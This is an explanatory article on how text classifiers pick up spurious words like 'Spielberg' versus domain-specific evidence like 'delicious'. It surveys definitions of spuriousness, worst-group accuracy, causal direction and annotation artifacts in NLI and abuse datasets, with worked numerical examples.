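# Telling spurious words from domain-specific evidence in text classifiers

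## What is a spurious word, and how does it differ from a word that belongs to its domain?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or toxic and harmless online comments. People collect thousands of texts and label each one correctly, and a training procedure then fits the program to whatever wording correlates with the labels. Much of what the program learns this way is sound. "Terrible" appears mostly in negative reviews because people use it to condemn things. But the name "Spielberg" also correlates with a label, because many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, even though the name doesn't express an opinion. It is a spurious word, meaning one that correlates with the label in a dataset without being evidence for it.

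A word can be useful in only one dataset without being spurious, which makes spurious words harder to find. "Delicious" is good evidence in restaurant reviews but almost useless for classifying film reviews, because film reviewers seldom use it. The word belongs to a domain, meaning a source or subject of texts with its own vocabulary.

### How a classifier learns from words

The simplest common design treats a text as a bag of words: a list of how often each word occurs, with the order thrown away. A method named logistic regression then gives every word in the vocabulary one weight. Teaching slides from Stanford University use +10 for "awesome", −10 for "abysmal" and −2 for "mediocre" as an illustration. To classify a review, the program multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and turns the sum into a probability:

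z = b + Σ (count of word × weight of word)

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With a bias of zero, a review that contains "awesome" once and "mediocre" once has a sum of 8, which gives a probability above 99.9% that the review is positive. The classifier labels any review with a sum above zero "positive". With more than two classes, each class has its own weight for each word, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score (O'Connor, 2024, *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*).

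Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probabilities depart from the labels. It uses only counts and labels, so a word's meaning plays no part. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a classifier of this type to sentences from film reviews and looked at words with large weights. The positive words included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Among the negative words were "boring", "failure" and "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films. The weight of "seagal" was larger than that of "failure".

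Most of the other experiments on this question used BERT, a language model from Google that is old by the standards of 2026. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained it on unlabelled text, where it learned to represent each token (a word or part of a word) using the words on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds one output layer and continues training on labelled texts, which is called fine-tuning. The output layer uses the numbers that the model computes for a special marker placed in front of the text. Because these numbers depend on context, "great" can count for less after "not". But BERT has no table of word weights in which to look up "Spielberg", so researchers have to estimate an importance score, which measures how much a word contributes to the model's predictions over a dataset. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating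 Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, derived their scores from the model's attention, which is roughly the degree to which the marker's numbers draw on each token.

Richer models also have this problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of a review that calls Spielberg a great storyteller but says this particular film fell flat, which the classifier labelled positive. The error may not be due to "Spielberg" alone, since the sentence also contains "great".

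### "Terrible", "delicious" and "Spielberg"

"Terrible" is a genuine word, meaning that it helps to determine the label, whether the review is of a film, a restaurant or a kettle. "Delicious" is a domain-specific genuine word. Wang and colleagues give it as an example from restaurant reviews and "ambitious" as one from film reviews. Wang and Culotta give a less obvious example, "typo", which is a complaint in reviews of Kindle e-books. It was missing from the 7,802 entries they had combined from two published lists of opinion words, so a general list of opinion words is not enough to recognise the genuine words of a domain.

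The next section gives the definitions, but a rough test is to replace a word and see whether the reviewer's verdict changes. Replacing "delicious" with "bland" changes the verdict, but replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name does not.

A computer given only counts cannot run that test. In an invented example, "Spielberg" occurs in 50 film reviews, of which 45 are positive, and "delicious" occurs in 60 restaurant reviews, of which 54 are positive. Both words predict the positive class 90% of the time, which is odds of nine to one. If each collection is large and has about as many positive as negative reviews, a logistic regression with either word as its only feature would give that word a weight of about ln 9, or 2.2. More data would not help, because both percentages could stay at 90.

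Real datasets behave in much the same way. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for suspicious patterns by having a language model propose candidates and filtering them with statistical tests. The search returned ten word patterns for each of two collections of film reviews, with an average odds ratio of about 5. (The odds ratio compares the odds of a label when the pattern is present with the odds when it is absent.) The patterns were sentiment words, which correlate with the label because the label records sentiment, so the tests had flagged genuine words as suspicious. A further check, which edited the words out while keeping the meaning of the text, cleared all 13 patterns that were frequent enough to test, though Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on only one BERT model.

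Their work also supports a distinction between a spurious word and a shortcut, which is a spurious word or pattern that a trained model relies on. Some writers, including Wang and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably. For example, MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10 for one of the labels. By Ravuru and Srivastava's test, neither BERT nor its successor RoBERTa used this pattern. A strong correlation in the data is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that a model relies on it.

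Moving the classifier to another dataset does not by itself separate spurious words from genuine domain-specific ones, because both can stop being useful there. The spurious "Spielberg" and the genuine "delicious" both lose their use in reviews of kitchen products, where both words are rare. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that genuine domain-specific words rank high on a list of suspected spurious words for the same reason that spurious ones do.

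Some researchers do not distinguish spurious words from words that belong to their domain. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, blame "domain-specific spurious tokens" for the poor performance of classifiers outside their own domain, and contrast these with markers of sentiment that hold everywhere. After training on hotel reviews, BERT had an F1, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both false alarms and misses, of 0.96 on hotel reviews and 0.73 on film reviews. The classifier may have relied on spurious words, or it may have learned good evidence about hotels, such as "spotless", that film reviewers have no reason to use. Harkare and colleagues have no category for words like "spotless", which are good evidence only in some domains. Their method flags as potentially spurious the quarter of tokens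 in each text that most influence the model's decision, and in a restaurant review these could easily include "delicious".

### What ordinary test accuracy hides

Developers normally shuffle their labelled texts, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest, so both parts contain the same accidental correlations. If 90% of the Spielberg reviews in the training part are positive, about 90% of those in the test part will be too, and a classifier that treats the name as praise will score higher for doing so.

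The problem also occurs outside text. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group many such cases as shortcut learning, in which a model finds a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, an image classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on. They point out that test data drawn in the same way as the training data cannot distinguish such a rule from the intended one.

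To see the damage, one has to divide the test texts into groups, as Wang and Culotta do for texts that contain a spurious word. In the majority group, the word points to the right label, as in positive reviews that mention Spielberg. In the minority group, it points to the wrong label, as in negative reviews that mention Spielberg or positive reviews that mention Seagal. Here is how the arithmetic might come out for an invented test set of 1,000 film reviews and a classifier that labels every review containing "Spielberg" as positive.

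| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "Spielberg" | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Negative, with "Spielberg" | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Positive, without it | 450 | 405 | 90% |
| Negative, without it | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Overall accuracy is 90%, but the classifier gets all five negative Spielberg reviews wrong. Correcting them would raise overall accuracy by only half a percentage point. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst, is 0%.

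Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed their groups as the table does, with one group for every combination of a label and a suspect attribute. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, gave the label y and the attribute a values of 1 or −1, so that the majority groups are those with a = y and the minority groups those with a = −y. The worst-group error is the largest error rate over the groups, and worst-group accuracy is one minus that error. This definition of a minority group also covers positive reviews without "Spielberg", even though a reader learns almost nothing from the absence of a rare name, so Wang and Culotta's narrower definition suits single words better.

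In the 2019 experiments, BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI averaged 82.5% but was only 65.7% on the worst group. The suspect attribute was the presence of negation words ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"), which were correlated with the contradiction label in the training data. Only 1,521 of about 206,000 training pairs contained a negation word and were labelled as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first). In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava measured a wider gap on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, with groups based on the label and on mentions of eight demographic identities. BERT's accuracy averaged 92.6% but was 59.0% on the worst group.

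Worst-group accuracy has two limitations. Minority groups are often tiny, and in a group of five reviews a single error changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points. More importantly here, someone has to choose a suspect word before the reviews can be grouped, and the measure doesn't show whether that word is spurious. For example, six of the 60 invented reviews containing "delicious" are negative, perhaps because the food looked delicious but had no taste. A classifier may well do badly on those six, but this would only show that "delicious" is fallible evidence, as almost all words are, not that it is spurious.

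### Two ways to go wrong

Anyone who sorts predictive words into spurious and genuine can err by keeping a spurious word or by discarding a genuine one. Wang and Culotta illustrate the first mistake by imagining a bad Spielberg film. Its hostile reviews all contain his name, which pushes the classifier towards "positive" each time. In toxicity detection, the same mistake affects people. Names of ethnic groups correlate with toxic comments because those groups are often harassed, so a classifier may flag a harmless comment merely for mentioning one.

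The other mistake is to discard a word that belongs to its domain. If "delicious" is removed from "The pasta was delicious", a classifier can only guess the label. In the invented data, the word points to the right label in 54 out of 60 reviews. Many of those reviews will contain other praise that the classifier can still use, but short ones may not.

The harm from keeping a spurious word or removing a domain-specific one depends on where the classifier is used. "Spielberg" and "delicious" rarely appear in reviews of kitchen products, so a developer who checked accuracy only there would hardly notice that "delicious" had been removed. Relying on "Spielberg" might still affect predictions there, because training can give the name weight that would otherwise have gone to words like "gripping", leaving those words with too little. Removing every word that doesn't transfer can therefore seem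 harmless, or even helpful, in the new domain, but the classifier will be less accurate when it is used on restaurant reviews again.

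## What makes a predictive word spurious?

Most definitions of a spurious word classify "Spielberg" the same way. They differ on words that carry meaning but still mislead in some texts, so two developers who set out to remove spurious words could remove different ones. Good words for testing a definition therefore include "delicious" and "not", which expresses no opinion by itself but reverses whatever follows it. Another is "unpredictable", which is a complaint about a car's steering but can be praise for a film's plot.

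Turney (2002), in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, used "unpredictable" to explain why his review classifier scored pairs of words instead of single ones. *Measuring Praise and Criticism* repeats the example but notes that an unpredictable plot may be merely neutral. The program compared how often web pages used a phrase near "excellent" and near "poor", then averaged the results over the review. Turney ruled out words like "Spielberg" in advance by skipping all proper nouns, so that the name of a film or a car could not affect the verdict. On 410 reviews from the website Epinions, the program was right about 84% of the car reviews but only 66% of the film reviews. He suspected that film reviewers often describe unpleasant things with approval. For example, a reviewer who gave *The Matrix* five stars enjoyed how a character seemed "even more evil", and the program counted the phrase heavily against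 the film.

### Should any single word predict the label?

The strictest definition makes nearly every useful word spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, assume that in a task meant to test language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. With two classes, this means that for every word

P(label is positive | word is present) = 0.5

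and with three classes the probability of each label should be one third. Any departure from these values is a spurious correlation. Their example is "amazing", which is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear after a negation, in sarcasm or in a metaphor, and so doesn't judge a review on that word alone. In their view, the correlation reveals more about word frequencies in film reviews than about whether a machine understands them.

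They provide a statistical test for such departures:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. In the previous section's invented data, 45 of 50 reviews with "Spielberg" and 54 of 60 with "delicious" were positive. With p₀ at 0.5, z is 5.7 for "Spielberg" and 6.2 for "delicious". Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI, and correcting for the number of tests gave them a threshold of about 5. Both words would exceed that threshold, and "delicious" scores higher only because it occurs in ten more reviews.

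"Unpredictable" could pass the same test. Suppose it occurs in 50 film reviews, 40 of them positive, and in 50 car reviews, 10 of them positive. If a developer pools the two collections, half of the 100 reviews are positive and z is zero. But a classifier trained on the film reviews alone would learn that the word is praise, and would misread most of the car complaints that contain it. Whether a word is spurious by this definition therefore depends on which texts the developer pools.

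Gardner and colleagues also model how the correlations get into a dataset. A person draws texts from a balanced source but rejects a fraction r of those in which "amazing" occurs with a negative label, and draws again each time. Among the texts with "amazing" that remain, the share with a positive label is

1 / (2 − r)

The share is 0.5 if the person rejects nothing and 0.9 if r is 8/9. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share at 0.9 and only makes the estimate more precise. The paper doesn't claim that people actually build datasets this way, but its model explains why large datasets contain so many detectable correlations, including very slight ones. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the strongest statistical evidence of a link to the neutral label.

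Models learn some of these links. Gardner and colleagues took a language model trained on SNLI and gave it inputs with a single word in one sentence and nothing in the other. The average probability it assigned to entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to that label than for the 50 with the weakest. They caution that nobody writes one-word inputs, so the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

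The definition is too strict, however, for anyone who only wants to sort reviews. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" helps classify film reviews accurately. They object to it only as evidence that a machine understands how people express sentiment. Their definition is therefore more useful to someone designing a language test than to a developer deciding whether to keep "delicious".

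Balancing single words across labels may not be enough to remove spurious correlations. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) constructs a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". The test designer could also balance the pairs, and then the groups of three. But once every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the dataset contains nothing a model could learn.

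Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. Readers assume by default that people are happy to receive a gift, for example, and drop such assumptions when the context contradicts them. By the same reasoning, a reader can take "delicious" as praise until something in the review shows otherwise.

### Predicting the label and affecting it

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) replies to Gardner and colleagues with a small artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a dish, then gives an opinion in two parts, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't" and an adjective such as "delicious". The grammar first generates the dish and a positive or negative opinion together. Pizza with a positive opinion and sushi with a negative one each have a probability of (1 + α)/4, while the two opposite combinations each have a probability of (1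 − α)/4. The number α, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the reviewers favour pizza over sushi. With α = 0.6, the first two combinations each have a probability of 0.4 and the other two each have a probability of 0.1.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sushi | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The chance of a positive label given "pizza" is therefore

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = (1 + α)/2 = 0.8

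Yet the name of the dish has no effect on the label. "The pizza was delicious" is positive, and it stays positive if someone changes "pizza" to "sushi". Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance, meaning that the label stays the same in every counterfactual version of the text, where only that feature is different. "Spielberg" works like "pizza" in this example. If the classifier is used in a city where diners prefer sushi, so that α is −0.6, the chance of a positive label given "pizza" falls to 0.2, and treating "pizza" as a positive sign becomes harmful.

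"Delicious" predicts a positive label for a different reason, since replacing it with "disappointing" changes the label. Setting α to zero would remove the correlation for "pizza" but not the one for "delicious". Eisenstein expects correlations like the one for "delicious" to be more durable. How often diners praise pizza varies from one domain to another, but the meaning of a word rarely does. This is a good argument for treating "delicious" differently from "Spielberg", even if both are rare in the new domain.

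It is less helpful with "unpredictable". The word means "hard to foresee" in both car and film reviews, but whether that is good depends on what it describes. Changing "plot" to "steering" in "the plot was unpredictable" turns praise into a complaint. The noun therefore affects the label, which Eisenstein's grammar does not allow for. By the replacement test, "unpredictable" is a genuine word in both domains, but a classifier that learned in one domain whether the word is positive or negative would be wrong in the other.

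The grammar also shows that a word can affect the label without predicting it. Suppose that half of the reviews are positive, and that 90% of the reviews in each class state their opinion plainly ("was delicious", "was disappointing") while the other 10% use a negation ("wasn't disappointing", "wasn't delicious"). A review with a favourable adjective is then positive 90% of the time. A review with a negation is positive half of the time, so the negation by itself doesn't predict the label. But adding or removing a negation reverses the label in every one of these reviews. If reviewers used the plain and negated forms equally often, the adjectives wouldn't predict the label either, but they would still affect it.

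Eisenstein concludes that a correlation with the label is necessary for a word to be spurious in the causal sense, but not sufficient. Every word in his grammar is uncorrelated with the label only if α is zero and reviewers negate half of their opinions, and a realistic grammar would add many more conditions. Almost every word in a real dataset will therefore correlate with some label to some degree. To pick out the spurious ones, someone has to know beforehand that the name of a dish is not an opinion about it, or that a film's actors do not determine whether a review is favourable. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires such domain knowledge.

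Even with that knowledge, Eisenstein's criterion puts "not" and "delicious" in the same category, because changing either can change the label. But only "delicious" relates to sentiment, and researchers first became interested in spurious words partly because models were relying on negation. Eisenstein suggests that a further principle might separate the two, such as preferring features that directly inform only a few kinds of label. This would favor "delicious", since "not" matters to almost any language task.

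### Necessary and sufficient words

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to distinguish "not" from "Spielberg". The first formalizes the replacement test, which Wang and Culotta had used to describe genuine correlations, and the second measures the effect of inserting the word. Let Xᵢ be the word at position i of a text, X₋ᵢ the rest of the text and Y the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the text would have if the word at that position were xᵢ.

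The probability of necessity (PN) is

PN = P( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

To apply it, take a text that contains the word and has the label y, replace the word with a random one that fits the sentence, and ask how likely the label is to change. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is

PS = P( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

This is the chance that inserting the word into a text that lacks it and has some other label would change the label to y. Both values depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts to describe a word in general.

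"Spielberg" has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, which makes it an irrelevant feature. Neither replacing the name nor adding it changes the label. "Not" has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one sentence says that a differential compounds to a hefty sum and the next says that it "will not grow", which is a contradiction. A reader can't determine the label without knowing whether "not" is there, but inserting "not" into an arbitrary sentence pair won't reliably produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary, and argue that they include many of the supposedly spurious features in language tasks.

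To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in question in 20 randomly chosen examples, then judged for themselves whether the label had changed. The estimated probability of necessity was 0.8 for negation and zero for a punctuation mark that they had planted in the data. These values are rough because the sample was so small, but the gap is wide enough to support the distinction.

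A word's category can change with context. Joshi and colleagues point out that "Titanic" helps determine the verdict in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". "Not" can also be irrelevant to whether two sentences contradict each other. For example, if one sentence reports an angry woman's remark containing "not" and the other says she was happy, they contradict each other whatever she said.

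In the last and most debatable step of their definition, Joshi and colleagues set a word's spuriousness to 1 − PS and call the word spurious if this is above zero. A word would then be non-spurious only if inserting it produced the label in every possible context. They acknowledge that this may be too strict, because context can change the effect of any feature, which would make all features spurious. In practice, they suggest accepting features with low spuriousness. Their example of high sufficiency is a whole sentence, "the movie is brilliant", and few single words could be as sufficient.

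*Probing the Probes* (2025), a paper on finding concepts in a model's internal activity, instead calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. "Spielberg" is spurious by both definitions, but "not" is spurious only by Joshi and colleagues' definition.

"Delicious" is hard to classify using these two probabilities. In "The pasta was delicious", replacing the word with "bland" changes the label but replacing it with "superb" does not, so its necessity depends on which replacements the language model generates. In a long review with five other compliments, replacing "delicious" is unlikely to change the label. Adding it to a hostile review seldom changes the label either, since a critic can praise the bread and condemn everything else. Averaged over long reviews, "delicious" might therefore score low on both measures, like "Spielberg". The two probabilities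 identify words that can change a label on their own, and may miss a genuine word that contributes only part of the evidence.

The distinction between irrelevant and necessary features also affects how to test a classifier. Replacing "Spielberg" with another name is a fair test because the prediction should stay the same. Deleting "not" should often change the prediction, and a model that loses access to a necessary feature may become less accurate. Testing whether a model relies too heavily on "not" requires texts that contain the word but have different labels.

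Ravuru and Srivastava screen for shortcuts similarly. They collect training texts that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it, such as negative reviews with "Spielberg". They then compare how often the model predicts the cue's usual label for these texts and for texts without the cue. A significantly higher rate for the texts with the cue suggests that the model relies on it. As with worst-group accuracy, a model that makes sensible use of "delicious" could also do badly on this test.

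Joshi and colleagues warn that texts chosen for such a test can be difficult for other reasons. They examined whether models predict that one sentence follows from another merely because the two share most of their words. On pairs where that prediction is wrong, the language model RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time for examples from MultiNLI but only 56.2% of the time for HANS, a test set built to check for this error. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, including certain passive sentences, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the drop.

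### What researchers usually mean by "spurious"

Formal definitions of this kind are rare in practice. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, many of them about images. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. The rest relied on one or more of four working meanings, which Bell and Wang call frames. The table gives the share of papers that used each frame and applies each frame to the four test words.

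| A correlation is acceptable if it ... | Papers | "Spielberg" | "Delicious" | "Not" | "Unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holds in unseen data (generalizability) | 44% | spurious | depends on the data | depends on the data | spurious if films and cars mix |
| is relevant to the task (relevance) | 36% | spurious | acceptable | acceptable in context | acceptable in context |
| does no social or ethical harm (harmfulness) | 28% | usually acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
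| is one that a person would use (human-likeness) | 18% | spurious | acceptable | acceptable in context | acceptable in context |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could use several meanings. Many papers never define the term explicitly, so the shares also include the reasons researchers gave for worrying about a correlation. The 44% is not limited to papers that formally define a spurious correlation as one that fails to generalize.

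"Delicious" can be spurious under one of the two most common meanings of the term but not the other. It is relevant to whether a restaurant review is favourable, and any human reader would use it. But it is of little use in reviews of kettles, so a developer could call it spurious by the generalizability standard. If the unseen data are instead restaurant reviews from another city, it generalizes well. Bell and Wang criticise researchers for rarely specifying the data to which a correlation should generalize. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so without that information any word could count as spurious by this standard.

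Words can also fail to generalize in different ways. "Delicious" is rare in reviews of kitchen products, but the few reviewers who use it, perhaps about the coffee from a machine, still mean it as praise, so the classifier only loses some evidence. "Unpredictable" may be common in the new domain but have the opposite sentiment there, which would push the classifier towards the wrong label. A single accuracy figure for the new domain doesn't distinguish between these failures.

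The other standards depend on choices too. Judging relevance requires a clear statement of the task. "Spielberg" is irrelevant to what a reviewer thought of a film, but it might be a fair clue if the task were to guess which films a particular customer will like. Judging human-likeness requires deciding which people to take as the model, and Bell and Wang note that some findings about human perception vary between societies. A correlation can also do harm even if it holds in new data, as may be true of the one between names of ethnic groups and toxic comments.

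### Does the text cause the label, or the label the text?

The replacement test assumes that the wording of a text determines its label. This is reasonable if an annotator reads each review and decides whether it is positive. But many datasets use the reviewer's own star rating as the label, and a diner who disliked the pasta may have chosen one star before writing the review. Changing "bland" to "delicious" in the review would not change the diner's opinion of the meal.

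Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the label but acknowledges that the direction is often open to dispute. If the label comes first, one can instead ask whether the reviewer would have written the word if the verdict had been different. Someone who hated the pasta would probably not have called it delicious, but someone who hated the film might still have mentioned Spielberg. Both versions of the test distinguish "delicious" from "Spielberg", so the dispute matters less for the basic distinction than for the statistics that researchers use to check a classifier.

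Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out why. They define counterfactual invariance for a classifier's predictions, whereas Eisenstein applies the term to the true label. Let Z be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of a film, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

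f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

In their example, a classifier that predicts the star rating of film reviews is not invariant to genre, because its predictions change when someone replaces "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", an actor in romances.

Nobody can observe how the same review would have read if the film had belonged to another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that an invariant classifier must show in ordinary data, and the pattern depends on the direction of cause and effect. If the label causes the text, the predictions must be statistically independent of Z among reviews with the same label. If the text causes the label and a shared outside cause links Z to the label, the predictions must be independent of Z across all reviews. For example, the label might be how many readers find a product review helpful, and Z might be the review's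 sentiment. Books might attract both more favourable reviews and more generous readers, which would link sentiment to helpfulness.

These two conditions can conflict. Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, as in Eisenstein's grammar with α = 0.6, and that a classifier labels every review correctly. It satisfies the first condition, because its predictions don't depend on the dish among reviews with the same true label. It fails the second, because it predicts "positive" for 80% of the pizza reviews and only 20% of the sushi reviews. Enforcing the second condition here would force the classifier to make mistakes. Even satisfying the right condition doesn't prove invariance, because a classifier can do so and still respond to Z in individual texts.

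Veitch and colleagues regard an author's sentiment as a cause of what the author writes. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu and Jin, 2023) describes three possibilities. A reviewer may give a rating and then justify it in writing, or may describe the experience first and then weigh it up to reach a rating. An annotator may also infer the rating from someone else's review. In the second and third cases, the text comes before the label.

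*Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tried to tell the first two cases apart from the reviews alone. It relied on a psychological finding that people who judge an experience quickly give most weight to its most intense moment and its end. A program scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. The paper assumed that the text had caused the star rating if the rating was closer to the average score of all the sentences, and that the rating had come first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. By this rule, the text came first in 56% of 34,851 Yelp reviews and 54% of 2,582 Amazon reviews, but in only 39% of 9,696 app reviews.

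These figures are indirect evidence at best, because the researchers did not ask any reviewers how they chose their ratings. One of their examples suggests that the method is fragile. A four-star review of a casino bar is full of praise and ends by advising customers to order two dipping sauces because one "just won't do". The program gave this last sentence a score of 1.60, as if it were a complaint. The average over all five sentences is about 3.9, while the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one is about 3.1, so under the rule the text counted as the cause of the rating. If the program had scored the tip as mild praise, at 4 for example, the two averages would have been about 4.4 and 4.3, and the result would have been the opposite. If review collections do mix the two directions, neither of the conditions that Veitch and colleagues derived will suit a whole collection.

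## Why do classifiers learn spurious words, and do large language models still do so?

Some spurious correlations in a dataset also exist in the world, such as the link between Spielberg's name and praise. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, 92% of the texts containing "spielberg" were positive. Other correlations arise from the way people write or select texts for a dataset, and might not appear in texts collected differently.

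### How people build correlations into datasets

Crowd workers, who are paid for small online tasks, wrote much of the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets. Each worker read a sentence and wrote three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true and one that could not be. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, even though it should be almost impossible to tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

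To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The value is zero if the word and the label are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Rare words can score high by accident, so the researchers added 100 to every count. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has adjusted counts of 100, 100 and 103 across the three labels, so its score is close to zero. A word that occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a high score.

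The high-scoring words suggest how the workers saved effort. For a sentence that had to be true (entailment), they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog" or "outdoors" for "beach". For one that might be true (neutral), they added a detail ("tall", "sad") or a reason ("because"). For a contradiction, they used "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a clue to contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the original photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They gave "animals outdoors" as an example for a photo of two dogs running through a field, and both words became clues to the label. Length was also a clue, as half of the SNLI sentences with 12 or more tokens were neutral.

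Careful or expert writers also leave such clues. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) found them in sentence pairs that physicians had written from clinical notes, where a contradiction often just said the patient was healthy. But expertise may weaken the clues. *IndoNLI* (2021), a collection of Indonesian sentence pairs, has one test set by lay writers and another by experts. In the lay set, the three words most strongly tied to contradiction were all negations, while in the expert set only one of the top three was.

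Models that did see both sentences seem to have used the clues too. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into easy ones, which their one-sentence classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of the three models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Part of that gap may arise because pairs without an obvious clue are also harder to reason about. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that standard models tend to do worst on neutral MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation, as one would expect if they treat "never" as a sign of contradiction.

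Some of these clues are related to the label. "Animal" is a more general word for "dog", and a model has to use this relation to infer that one sentence follows from the other. The model goes wrong when it treats "animal" as evidence even though the other sentence doesn't mention one. Gururangan and colleagues therefore warn against deleting the easy pairs, which would remove useful examples of such reasoning. Deleting them could also create new clues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a clue for the other two labels.

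In datasets of abusive posts, spurious correlations often come from how researchers search for the posts. Abuse is rare in a random sample of social media, so researchers look for it with lists of slurs or in discussions of heated topics. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls this topic-biased sampling and warns that it can create spurious correlations between language and labels. A classifier may associate even a harmless topic such as sport with abuse if most of the posts about it in the dataset are abusive.

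Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) showed in *Detection of Abusive Language* that this bias had inflated published results. When they reduced the bias to make conditions more realistic, classifiers scored much lower on popular datasets. Datasets with more implicit abuse, which is abuse without openly offensive words, were affected more. This is probably because implicit abuse contains few words that actually indicate abuse, so the topic is the easiest thing for a classifier to learn. *Finding Good Representations of Emotions for Text Classification* (2018) gives an example of the bias, in which models trained to detect abuse were likely to classify "You are a good woman" as sexist because of the word "woman".

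Searching for slurs doesn't guarantee that many of the posts found will be abusive. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets and finds that the one with the most slurs and profanity had the smallest share of truly abusive posts among its offensive ones. Many people swear without attacking anyone. So a slur, which looks like the clearest example of a genuine word for this task, can be weak evidence of abuse in a dataset collected by searching for slurs.

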